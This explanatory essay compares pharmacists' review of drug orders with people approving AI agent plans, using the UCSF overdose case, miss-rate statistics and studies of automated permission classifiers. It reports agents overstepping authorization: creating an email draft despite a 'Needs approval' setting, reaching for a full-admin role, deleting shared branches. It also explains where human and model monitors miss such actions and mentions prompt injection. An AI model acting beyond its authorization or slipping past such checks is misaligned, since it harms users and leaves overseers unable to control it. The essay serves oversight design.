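# What a Human Approver Needs to See to Catch a Bad Agent Plan

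## How drug orders and agent plans are approved

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on a person's behalf, such as by running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or making purchases. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so most agents stop at certain points and wait for a person, the approver, to accept or reject what they propose. The approver responds to an approval request, a screen or message that often contains a short account of what the agent intends to do or has already done, called a plan summary.

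Hospitals have used a step similar to agent plan approval for decades. A doctor enters a drug order in a computer, and a pharmacist checks it before the drug leaves the pharmacy. In both procedures, most requests are fine, and the approver has to notice the occasional bad one while other work waits. Hospital researchers have long measured how well approvers do this and how changes to the screen affect their performance, whereas most studies of people approving agent actions date from 2025 and 2026. The hospital research is therefore useful to designers of agent approval screens, though parts of it apply poorly to agents.

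### The path of a drug order

Computerized prescriber order entry (CPOE) is software in which clinicians enter drug and test orders directly. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) traces an order through US hospitals and compares the process with practice at Helsinki University Hospital. The prescriber works in a structured form that offers the most common doses and frequencies, and sees little besides the drug, amount, unit, route and schedule. The software compares the order with the patient's record and shows a warning if, for example, the dose looks high for someone with weak kidneys or the patient already takes the same drug.

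The order then goes to a pharmacist, who reviews it in a step called pharmacist verification. The pharmacist works through a queue of orders and can open the patient's chart beside each one to see the patient's weight, allergies, laboratory results and other drugs. In US hospitals, the pharmacist reviews every order before the drug is released, except when the order is urgent or a physician is present. A nurse cannot take a routine drug out of the ward's automated cabinet until the pharmacist has finished.

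After verification, pharmacy technicians or machines pick the drug, mostly as single packaged doses with barcodes. At the bedside, the nurse reads the order on an electronic administration record and scans the drug, and the software checks that the patient, drug, dose, time and route match the order. The scan catches a wrong package or patient, but not a wrong order that a doctor and a pharmacist have both accepted, which is why Shermock and colleagues call verification a crucial defensive step.

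In most Finnish hospitals, nurses can give a drug before anyone has verified the order. Pharmacists review a limited set of orders, such as those for high-risk drugs, on weekdays and after the fact. Helsinki University Hospital is the first in the country whose software lets pharmacists review orders in advance. Designers of agents face the same choice of whether a person should approve an action beforehand or inspect it afterwards.

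In an early and much-cited study, David Bates and colleagues tracked medication errors on hospital wards in Boston before the hospital introduced CPOE and for several years after. Excluding missed doses, the error rate fell 81 percent, from 142 to 26.6 per 1,000 patient-days. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 paper, still gives that percentage as the upper end of the benefit for hospital inpatients. Most of the errors counted hurt nobody, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes over the same years. Still, a fall that large is hard to attribute entirely to other changes, and nobody who studies these systems proposes a return to paper.

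### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013 a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He was due one dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening. He took 38½ doses, one pill at a time, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the people involved and made the case central to his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The hospital had computerized order entry (CPOE), dose warnings, pharmacist verification, a dispensing robot and barcode scanning, and all of them worked as designed.

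The resident's first order was correct, but the software calculated a dose that didn't match a whole number of tablets. The pharmacist followed hospital policy and asked the resident to re-enter the order with the rounded dose. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, gives that dose as one 160-milligram tablet. The resident typed 160, but the dose field was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied 160 milligrams by the boy's weight, which came to one tablet for every kilogram he weighed.

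The resident's screen showed the expected number in the dose field, with an easily overlooked unit beside it. An overdose warning then appeared, and the resident clicked it away. It looked much like the many trivial warnings the system produced every day. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter puts the monthly total at 30,000 alerts for UCSF's doctors and 160,000 for its pharmacists.

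The pharmacist had asked for 160 and received an order with 160 in it. An overdose warning appeared on this screen too, and the pharmacist dismissed it as well. In an interview, Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter described four pharmacists working in a room the size of a camper van, with alerts on every other medication. Staff read the correct number but missed the unit. Seegert reports Wachter's diagnosis that they saw what they expected to see.

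The order went next to the robot, which packed the full amount. Wachter told Lean Blog that a technician pouring tablets from a jar would probably have stopped halfway and tapped the pharmacist on the shoulder.

That left the nurse, who was filling in on an unfamiliar floor. Unlike the doctor and the pharmacist, the nurse could see the pile of tablets, and found the order odd. But the order had already gone through both of them, and the nurse relied on the scanner to settle the matter. When the nurse scanned the first tablet, the software showed that 38 more were due. Wachter says the barcode's function at that stage is to "defend the order". The nurse also didn't want to look foolish in front of new colleagues. Wachter later asked what the nurse had been thinking, and the answer, reported in The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), was "what a good kid he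 is to take all of these pills".

Hours later the boy had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived, after about an extra week in intensive care.

Wachter counts five or six chances to catch the error after the first slip, but that count overstates the protection because each person relied on someone else's judgment. The resident typed the number the pharmacist had supplied, the pharmacist accepted an order containing that same number, and the nurse took both acceptances as evidence that the dose was right. The scanner only compared the tablets with the order they had all accepted. Only the overdose warning compared the dose with outside facts. It was right both times, but the two people who saw it had learned to ignore warnings in that form.

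Despite this case, Wachter said in an interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, that he would not go to a hospital that lacked computerized ordering or barcoding. He also cited a study of roughly 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6 percent of them to technology. He thinks the true share is higher, since few people would blame the software when a doctor misses one alert among dozens.

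### The approval points of an agent task

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clear unused files out of a project and update its backup script. The programmer could be asked for approval at any of three points, and would see quite different things at each.

The earliest approval point is the plan, before work starts. The agent reads the project without changing anything and proposes a list of steps, such as deleting the old exports folder, rewriting the script, and running the tests. The programmer accepts the list or sends it back. A bad idea is easiest to stop at this point, but the programmer is judging only what the agent says it will do. The plan's safety depends on the state, meaning facts about the world such as whether the exports folder is really unused, and the plan summary may leave those facts out.

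The next kind of approval is for a single command. When the agent is about to delete the folder, the approval request shows the exact command, often with a line of explanation that the agent wrote. The approver can't tell from the command whether another program still reads from that folder every night. Of the three kinds, this is the most like the pharmacist's queue, where orders also arrive one at a time, except that the pharmacist can open the patient's chart.

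The last stage at which a programmer can approve an agent's work is the finished result, when they read the changed lines and keep or discard them. The programmer has the most evidence at this stage, and this review may be the only approval needed for text file edits that are easy to reverse. It comes too late to prevent the deletion of a folder with no backup or the sending of an email, just as a Finnish pharmacist's review comes too late when the patient has already taken the drug.

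Commercial products mix these. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the documentation for the company's coding agent Claude Code, lists six settings:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files in the working folders, and a few other harmless actions | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands such as move and copy | Code that the user is reviewing anyway |
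| Plan | Reads, plus commands that a second AI model approves where that feature is available | Exploring before changing anything |
| Auto | Everything, with background safety checks | Long tasks, fewer prompts |
| Don't ask | Reads files in the working folders and uses tools approved in advance; the software refuses most other requests | Locked-down scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Everything | Isolated machines only |

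In Auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in place of a person. Recent versions start interactive sessions in this mode by default, so a model is now the usual approver for many users. A few actions still prompt the user in nearly every mode, including commands that would delete critical folders and the use of any tool for which the user has written an explicit "ask" rule.

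Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The proposals and products had little in common. Only three of the 21 proposals rely on asking the user to judge each action, and twelve include features meant to spare users from specifying their permissions, but four of the five products asked often. Where they did not ask, a model usually decided, and users could see little of how it did so.

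The label on a permission setting seems to be weak evidence of when a person gets to decide. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool, "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and when questioned it replied that it had inferred permission from the request. OpenAI's ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action under a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to turn that off. OpenAI's agent mode, which drives a remote browser, didn't let users set such policies, and it opened Gmail freely.

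A request for approval can come from the software around the model, which blocks an action until a person answers, or from the model itself, which has to recognize that it should ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested the second arrangement by giving models a written policy and a task, then answering their questions with an approval, a denial or an approval with changes. The models acted without approval where the policy required it in only 2 of 600 cases. Once they had an answer, most model families carried out exactly what the person had approved, and the remaining failures in the approval condition came from models that asked a second time. This obedience is reassuring, but it has the same limit as the barcode scan at UCSF, since an agent that does exactly what the approver accepted will also carry out a bad plan.

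### Rules that require human review

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, requires a pharmacist to review medication orders before release, with exceptions much like those above. The best-known rule for AI, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, is less specific. It requires providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and education, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for themselves. The article requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organizations that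 use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. Under amendments that the EU's Council and Parliament agreed in May 2026, the date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety law covers. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

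### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In both settings, one party proposes an action, software screens it, and a person with limited time approves or rejects it based on a short display. Later steps mostly check that the action matches what was approved. The mistakes the UCSF staff made can also happen outside medicine. A programmer can recognize a familiar folder name and miss the path that precedes it, click through the fortieth prompt of the afternoon, or assume that a plan is sound because it passed an automatic review.

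But a pharmacist is a trained specialist whose job is to review orders, with a license at stake. The approver of an agent's action may be anyone with an account, and is usually busy with something else. Research on these approvals is limited even for software practitioners. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that earlier work explains how developers tell agents what they want, but offers limited insight into how they interpret and answer permission requests while an agent is running.

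The source of the facts is probably a more important difference. The pharmacist can check an order against a record the prescriber did not write, which includes the weight a nurse measured and kidney function results from a laboratory. The approver of an agent's plan often has only the agent's account of what it found and what it intends to do. If the agent has misread a file, its summary will repeat the error, and the approver will see nothing on the screen that reveals it.

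Pharmacists also face mostly honest mistakes by doctors who would welcome a correction, though some people do forge prescriptions and steal drugs. An agent, by contrast, may be acting under prompt injection, instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it. Ten of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed assume a well-meaning agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection or plain error, and six treat outside tools as possible adversaries. An attacker can choose a harmful action because it will look routine to the approver, and studies of accidental overdoses don't measure how people handle such attacks.

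Drug orders are also far more uniform than agent plans. A hospital stocks a finite list of drugs, each with a known range of doses, so software could detect that 38½ tablets was wrong. Agents can take an almost unlimited range of actions, and no reference table gives the normal number of files to delete. After the pharmacist approves an order, a nurse still has to check it and may refuse it, but often nobody checks an agent's plan after the approver does.

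The person approving an agent's plan often set the task and knows its purpose, whereas a pharmacist has to guess what the doctor was trying to achieve. A programmer who never wanted the exports folder touched can reject a plan that changes it without knowing anything about the file system. This advantage helps approvers catch plans that miss the purpose of the task, but it helps much less when a plan serves the purpose and has a harmful side effect.

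The hospital evidence therefore deserves more weight on some questions than on others. Findings about how people read a display or react to a warning depend on ordinary human attention, so there is reason to expect them to hold for people approving agent plans. The share of errors that reviewers catch is less likely to carry over, because it also depends on a pharmacist's training and an independent chart, and most people who approve agent actions have neither.

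## Estimating how many bad plans get through

The miss rate is the share of bad plans that the approver accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good plans that the approver refuses. The harm from these errors also depends on the base rate, the share of all plans that are bad.

People easily confuse these rates, usually in the approver's favor. At one teaching hospital, observers spent seven months checking 140,755 doses that pharmacy technicians had filled and found errors in 5,075, a base rate of 3.6 percent. Pharmacists caught 79 percent of the errors during routine verification, a miss rate of 21 percent. Because most doses were right to begin with, only 0.75 percent of all doses would have left the pharmacy with an unnoticed error. The 0.75 percent figure sounds far better than the 21 percent miss rate, and it would fall if the technicians made fewer errors, even if the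 pharmacists checked no better.

### Refusing more without seeing more

Suppose two programmers review the same agent's plans, and one catches twice as many bad ones. That programmer may be better at recognizing a bad plan, or may refuse anything that looks a little odd. Psychologists separate these explanations with signal detection theory, a way of analyzing yes-or-no decisions. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory's two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is the threshold at which the person decides a target is present. For an approver, the target is a bad plan, and deciding that one is present means refusing the plan.

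In this theory, each plan arouses some level of suspicion in the approver. Bad plans arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, because some good plans look alarming and some bad ones look routine. The approver refuses every plan that arouses more suspicion than the threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good plans and for bad ones, then:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

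threshold = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The catch rate is 1 minus the miss rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z of 50 percent is 0 and z of 84 percent is about 1. An approver with a sensitivity of 0 refuses good and bad plans equally often. An approver with a high threshold is reluctant to refuse.

For an approver whose sensitivity stays at 1, lowering the threshold has this effect:

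| Good plans refused | Bad plans caught | Bad plans missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 85% |
| 10% | 39% | 61% |
| 30% | 68% | 32% |

The approver catches more than four times as many bad plans at the lowest threshold as at the highest, but is no better at recognizing them. A new screen can have the same effect if its red type and stern wording make people refuse more plans of every kind. A test that includes only bad plans would make that screen look like a success, so the designer also needs to measure how often people refuse good plans. A lower threshold may still be the right choice where a bad approval could destroy a database, but it will interrupt approvers more often.

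### What pharmacists catch and miss

Much of the hospital evidence covers only the errors that pharmacists caught. *The Epidemiology of Prescribing Errors* (Bobb, Gleason and colleagues, 2004) reports on one week in early 2002 at a 700-bed hospital in Chicago, where doctors still wrote orders by hand. The investigators asked the 44 staff pharmacists to save every order with an error that they had to correct. Two reviewers then had to agree that the order was wrong.

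The week's 17,808 orders contained 1,111 confirmed errors, or 6.2 percent. The reviewers judged that most would have done no harm, but that 342 would have hurt the patient or required extra monitoring. They attributed nearly two thirds of the 342 to the prescriber not knowing enough about the drug, such as how to adjust the dose for the patient's condition. A pharmacist is well placed to see such mistakes, unlike most people who approve agent actions.

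The pharmacists stopped many errors, but their miss rate is unknown because the investigators did not review the orders that the pharmacists let through. The base rate of bad orders is therefore at least 6.2 percent. If the pharmacists missed one bad order in five, about 7.8 percent of all orders were bad. If they missed half, about 12.5 percent were.

A 2013 University of Houston thesis, *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, has the opposite gap because it counted only errors that got past the pharmacist. At a large Houston hospital, 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders in a year, and staff reported 92 errors, or 4.87 per 100,000. Kevin Garey, who co-wrote the published study, told Pharmacy Times that the process was "remarkably safe".

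That may be true, but 4.87 per 100,000 is a share of all orders, not a miss rate, and most of those orders presumably had no error for the pharmacist to miss. It also includes only errors that somebody later discovered and chose to report. At another hospital, pharmacy staff searched the records and the medication carts for errors and also invited anonymous reports. The reports accounted for only 4.25 percent of the errors found.

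The Chicago base rate suggests how misleading the Houston figure could be. If 6.2 percent of the Houston orders had been bad, the pharmacists would have faced about 117,000 bad orders, and 92 misses would mean they caught more than 99.9 percent of them. The base rate in Houston may well have been lower, but for 92 misses to fit a miss rate of one in five, only about one order in 4,100 could have been bad. It is much more likely that most of the misses were never reported.

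Incident counts can also include errors that no approver could have stopped. *Prevention of pediatric medication errors by hospital pharmacists* found that, at a children's hospital where pharmacists reviewed every order, half of the potentially harmful errors occurred when staff gave the drug, after the pharmacist's check. A company that divides reported incidents by approved agent actions will count some incidents that came from the way the agent carried out a sound plan, and it may miss bad approvals that never come to light, such as one that leaked a file.

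The Houston figures are more useful for comparing shifts, if staff reported errors as readily on busy days as on quiet ones. According to Pharmacy Times, there were 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders each, 8.44 when they verified 201 to 400, and 11.11 when they verified more than 400. Some increase is expected, because a pharmacist who checks more orders has more chances to err. But errors more than tripled between the lowest band and the middle one while orders per pharmacist roughly doubled, so accuracy per order probably fell, unless the busier shifts also had more pharmacists on duty. Experience made no statistically significant difference.

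To measure misses, researchers have to know where the errors are. In the Netherlands, a group of hospital pharmacists writes descriptions of test patients, modeled on real ones, and adds prescribing errors to their medication lists. Every three months, the group emails two of these test patients to about 55 percent of Dutch hospital pharmacies, which have a month to report the errors they find (Beex-Oosterhuis and de Vogel, 2024, *National monitor for the quality of medication surveillance*). In an earlier study, 57 Dutch hospital pharmacies reviewed similar test patients and missed 41 percent of the errors, even though they knew that the patients were tests.

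Pharmacists seem to do better when they only have to compare two things. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, showed 30 US pharmacists photographs of filled medicine bottles beside a reference image of the correct drug. In the trials without AI advice, the pharmacists rejected 81.2 percent of the wrong fills and accepted 94.6 percent of the right ones. By the formula above, these rates give a sensitivity of about 2.5. The catch rate is close to the 79 percent at the teaching hospital, where pharmacists also checked filled doses.

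The Dutch pharmacies had to judge whether a drug suited a patient, which is probably harder than checking whether a pill matches a picture. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much harder. An approver who sees an agent's command has a task more like the Dutch one, because the approver has to decide whether the command should run, even if it is exactly what the agent meant to run.

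An average catch rate can also hide specific errors that people often miss. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation of giving an opioid, nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians handled a median of six out of eight hazards correctly, but 95 percent drew up the correct volume and only 55 percent noticed a documented allergy. A single miss rate for agent plans would likewise combine errors that nearly every approver catches with errors that half of them miss.

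### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct measurement of how often people catch a dangerous agent action. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a purpose-built environment and answer its permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behavior was of interest.

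Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6 percent and a miss rate of 86.4 percent. With a sample this large, chance would move the catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

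Even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still approve about 59 percent of them. Real users might do better because the testers were not working in their own code and had little to lose, whereas a programmer whose own database was at stake would presumably read more carefully. The testers' unfamiliarity with the project is a weaker explanation for the commands they missed, since the commands were supposed to be obviously dangerous. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

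Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made its automatic check the default, and a low score for human reviewers supported that decision. The company designed the test and chose the commands, which the article describes only as clearly dangerous. An outside group could have picked subtler or more blatant commands and reported a different number. This doesn't cast doubt on the count of 143, but it is a good reason to want a replication by a group that doesn't sell an automatic check.

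A more serious gap is that Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for the testers, so we can't tell from the 13.6 percent whether they could distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they also refused 13.6 percent of the harmless prompts, their sensitivity was 0, meaning they couldn't distinguish them at all. Their false rejection rate was probably lower, since Anthropic reports that people refuse only 3 percent of individual permission prompts in ordinary use. At that rate, the testers' sensitivity would be about 0.8, so they could distinguish the two to some degree, though much less well than Lester's pharmacists could tell a right pill from a wrong one.

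The decline over a session also has more than one possible cause. Testers may have grown tired, or learned from dozens of harmless prompts that they never needed to refuse. But people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the group that had already seen 50 may have included more careless testers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the drop from 17 to 5 percent overstates how much individual testers' attention declined.

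### Why people miss rare errors

People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a 2025 paper, describes the original finding by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of displays that contained a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners also show the effect, and training doesn't remove it.

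Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. Searchers' threshold for reporting a target, meaning how much evidence they needed first, rose sharply, by 1.8 standard deviations on the combined measure. Their sensitivity, or ability to distinguish targets from everything else, showed no reliable change. The size of the shift in threshold is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished, and because fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include.

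Some of this reluctance is reasonable. If a plan has a feature that is 20 times as common among bad plans as among good ones, and half of all plans are bad, the probability that this one is bad is about 95 percent. If only one plan in 1,000 is bad, the probability is about 2 percent, and refusing makes sense only when a bad approval does at least about 50 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Deleting the only copy of a folder easily meets that condition. But an approver who has settled into a high threshold for refusing over an afternoon of harmless edits may apply it to the deletion as well.

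The threshold may not be the whole explanation. Searchers can also give up sooner when targets are rare, and their minds can wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier experiments in which researchers forced people to wait before answering, or showed them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Neither remedy eliminated the low-prevalence effect, so a three-second delay on the "approve" button is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. Becker and colleagues had more success adding known targets to the task, which is one reason to plant bad plans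 among real ones.

It is less clear how far this applies to plans, which people have to read and judge rather than scan for a shape. Feedback seems to matter a great deal. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right. Without such feedback, the shift reverses in some tasks where people sort items into categories. As one kind of item becomes rare, people widen the category to include milder cases. An approver who rarely sees bad plans and gets no feedback might start refusing harmless ones.

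People who approve agents' commands probably get feedback that makes them more likely to miss bad ones. Each time they approve a command and nothing visibly breaks, approving it seems to have been correct, even if the command caused damage that appears a week later.

The evidence from drug checking is mixed. In the trial by Lester and colleagues, 24 percent of the fills were wrong, but they put the dispensing error rate in practice at about 1.5 percent of prescriptions. If rarity affects pharmacists as it affects people searching displays, the 81.2 percent catch rate is too high for a working pharmacy. Yet pharmacists at the teaching hospital caught 79 percent of errors when only 3.6 percent of doses were wrong. That comparison doesn't suggest a large rarity effect, but the two groups worked under very different conditions, and neither study varied the share of errors. A designer should expect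 some loss when bad plans are rare, without assuming that it will match the rise from 7 to 30 percent.

### An example with 10,000 requests

Two formulas turn these rates into numbers that a team can plan around:

bad approvals = requests × base rate × miss rate

needless refusals = requests × (1 − base rate) × false rejection rate

Suppose an organization's agents make 10,000 approval requests in a month and 10 of them are bad. Suppose also that the approvers catch 13.6 percent of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and refuse 10 percent of good ones, a figure invented for this example. They will approve about 9 of the bad requests (10 × 0.864) and refuse 999 of the good ones (9,990 × 0.10).

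These approvers refuse about 1,000 plans in all, and only one or two of those refusals stop a bad plan. They are right about 90 percent of the time, but a person who approved everything would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless as a measure when bad plans are this rare.

Other combinations of rates give different results for the same 10,000 requests:

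| Rates used | Bad plans caught | Good plans refused | Bad approvals | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 13.6% | 10% | 8.6 | 999 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts, same invented false rejection rate | 5% | 10% | 9.5 | 999 |
| Testers' catch rate, with users' ordinary refusal rate | 13.6% | 3% | 8.6 | 300 |
| Lester's pharmacists without AI advice | 81.2% | 5.4% | 1.9 | 539 |

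The pharmacists' rates come from an easier task with far more errors in it, so the last row is closer to an optimistic case than a forecast. Even in that row, the approver refuses 539 good requests and stops about eight bad ones, or 66 needless refusals for each bad request stopped. When only one request in 1,000 is bad, most of the requests that even a skilled approver refuses will be good.

The base rate is the hardest of these inputs to estimate, because a team knows only about the bad requests it has found. The number of bad approvals is proportional to the base rate, so if a team has found 10 bad requests and missed another 10, its estimate of bad approvals will be half what it should be.

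The organization has more control over the number of requests. If software could safely approve 9,000 of the good ones without asking, people would see only 1,000 requests, including the 10 bad ones. At the same false rejection rate, needless refusals would fall from 999 to 99. Bad approvals would stay at about 9 if the catch rate did not change, but it might improve, because bad requests would be ten times as common in the queue and fewer approvers would reach their fiftieth prompt of the session.

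## Deciding which actions to put before a person

Most of what an agent does is harmless, and every approval request takes the approver's time and attention, so a designer has to decide which actions should wait for a person. Four arrangements are common, and most products mix them.

An agent can ask for approval of every action, which is close to how US hospitals handle drug orders. The designer then doesn't have to work out which actions are dangerous, but the approver gets many requests, almost all of them for actions that nobody would refuse.

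Another approach is to require approval only for actions that could do serious harm or are irreversible. The agent might edit files freely in a folder with a full version history, but stop before it sends an email. Such rules are easy to write and audit. But the same command can be safe or disastrous depending on the state of the system. Deleting a folder matters little if there is a backup, and a rule based only on the type of action doesn't account for that.

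An agent can also ask for approval once, for the whole plan, and then carry it out. The approver sees how the steps fit together and makes one decision instead of one for each step. But that approval doesn't cover how the agent responds if it discovers something unexpected halfway through.

Finally, software can review each action and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. This interrupts people least, but no person sees the bad actions that the software allows. The case for this arrangement therefore depends heavily on the software's miss rate.

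### Approving every command

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and it suspects that many users click through without reading them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because even a perfect approver would accept nearly every command when dangerous ones are rare.

People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that exempts some shell commands from approval. Many of these rules exempt a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. About 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

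People use full automatic approval more as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions used it about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to replace approving with watching, which may work for a long edit that someone can stop and undo, but not for a deletion that finishes within a second. If a designer requires approval for every action, many users will probably end up with no approval step at all.

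### Approving the plan

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, 13 times the rate for single commands. Anthropic reads this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible. But the rate doesn't show how often users catch dangerous plans, because they may also reject a plan that uses the wrong library, leaves out a step or misunderstands the request. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous plans users accepted. If one plan in 100 were dangerous and users rejected every one of those, 38 of every 39 rejected plans would still not be dangerous.

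The rejections suggest that people use their knowledge of what they wanted when they review a plan, but rarely when they review a command. Whether that knowledge prevents harm depends on how specific the plan is. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on one laptop. The user would probably have approved a plan with the line "remove old branches", even though it didn't specify which branches the agent could delete.

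### How an automated check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the mode decides which actions to allow. The mode applies fixed rules first. The agent can read and search files without review, and can take actions the user has exempted, although the software ignores exemptions broad enough to allow any command. The agent can also edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second AI model, called the classifier.

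The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't sway the decision, and tool outputs because they may contain prompt injections. The classifier first quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If it decides to block, it evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step. It checks the action against more than twenty blocking rules, covering actions such as irreversible deletion and changes to shared systems, and then against a short list of exceptions. It also checks whether the user authorized the action, and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized.

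When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking the user. In one case that Anthropic describes, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because the role allowed far more than the user had requested.

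The second look blocks fewer harmless actions but misses more dangerous ones. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones, and the full procedure blocked 0.4 percent. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the second look raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate with the second look could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to.

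### How the check performs in use and on ambiguous requests

Anthropic also compared the classifier with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. It used a model to grade sessions flagged by its safety systems for how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

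These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions are presumably much lower. Users also chose their own mode, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and anyone who does so will use manual approval for the work in which serious harm is most likely. This could explain some or all of the gap.

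Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found far more misses in an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 routine tasks in which the goal was clear but the request left the exact targets or the acceptable risk open. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the system allowed 81 percent of those that went beyond what the user had authorized. One reason is that 36.8 percent of the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. But among the actions it did review, the classifier blocked 29.7 percent of the unauthorized ones and 31.9 percent of the authorized ones, a sensitivity of about 0, so it could not distinguish between them on these tasks.

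Ji and colleagues see no contradiction with Anthropic's 17 percent and attribute the difference to the deliberately ambiguous workload. A later study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, supports this explanation. They ran the same tasks on three products and found miss rates of 54 percent for Claude Code, 80 percent for Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93 percent for OpenAI's Codex. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a request to delete old files from certain projects didn't say that the agent could delete only the user's own files.

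A checker cannot enforce a rule it was never given, and using a more capable model as the checker did not solve this problem. Misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block.

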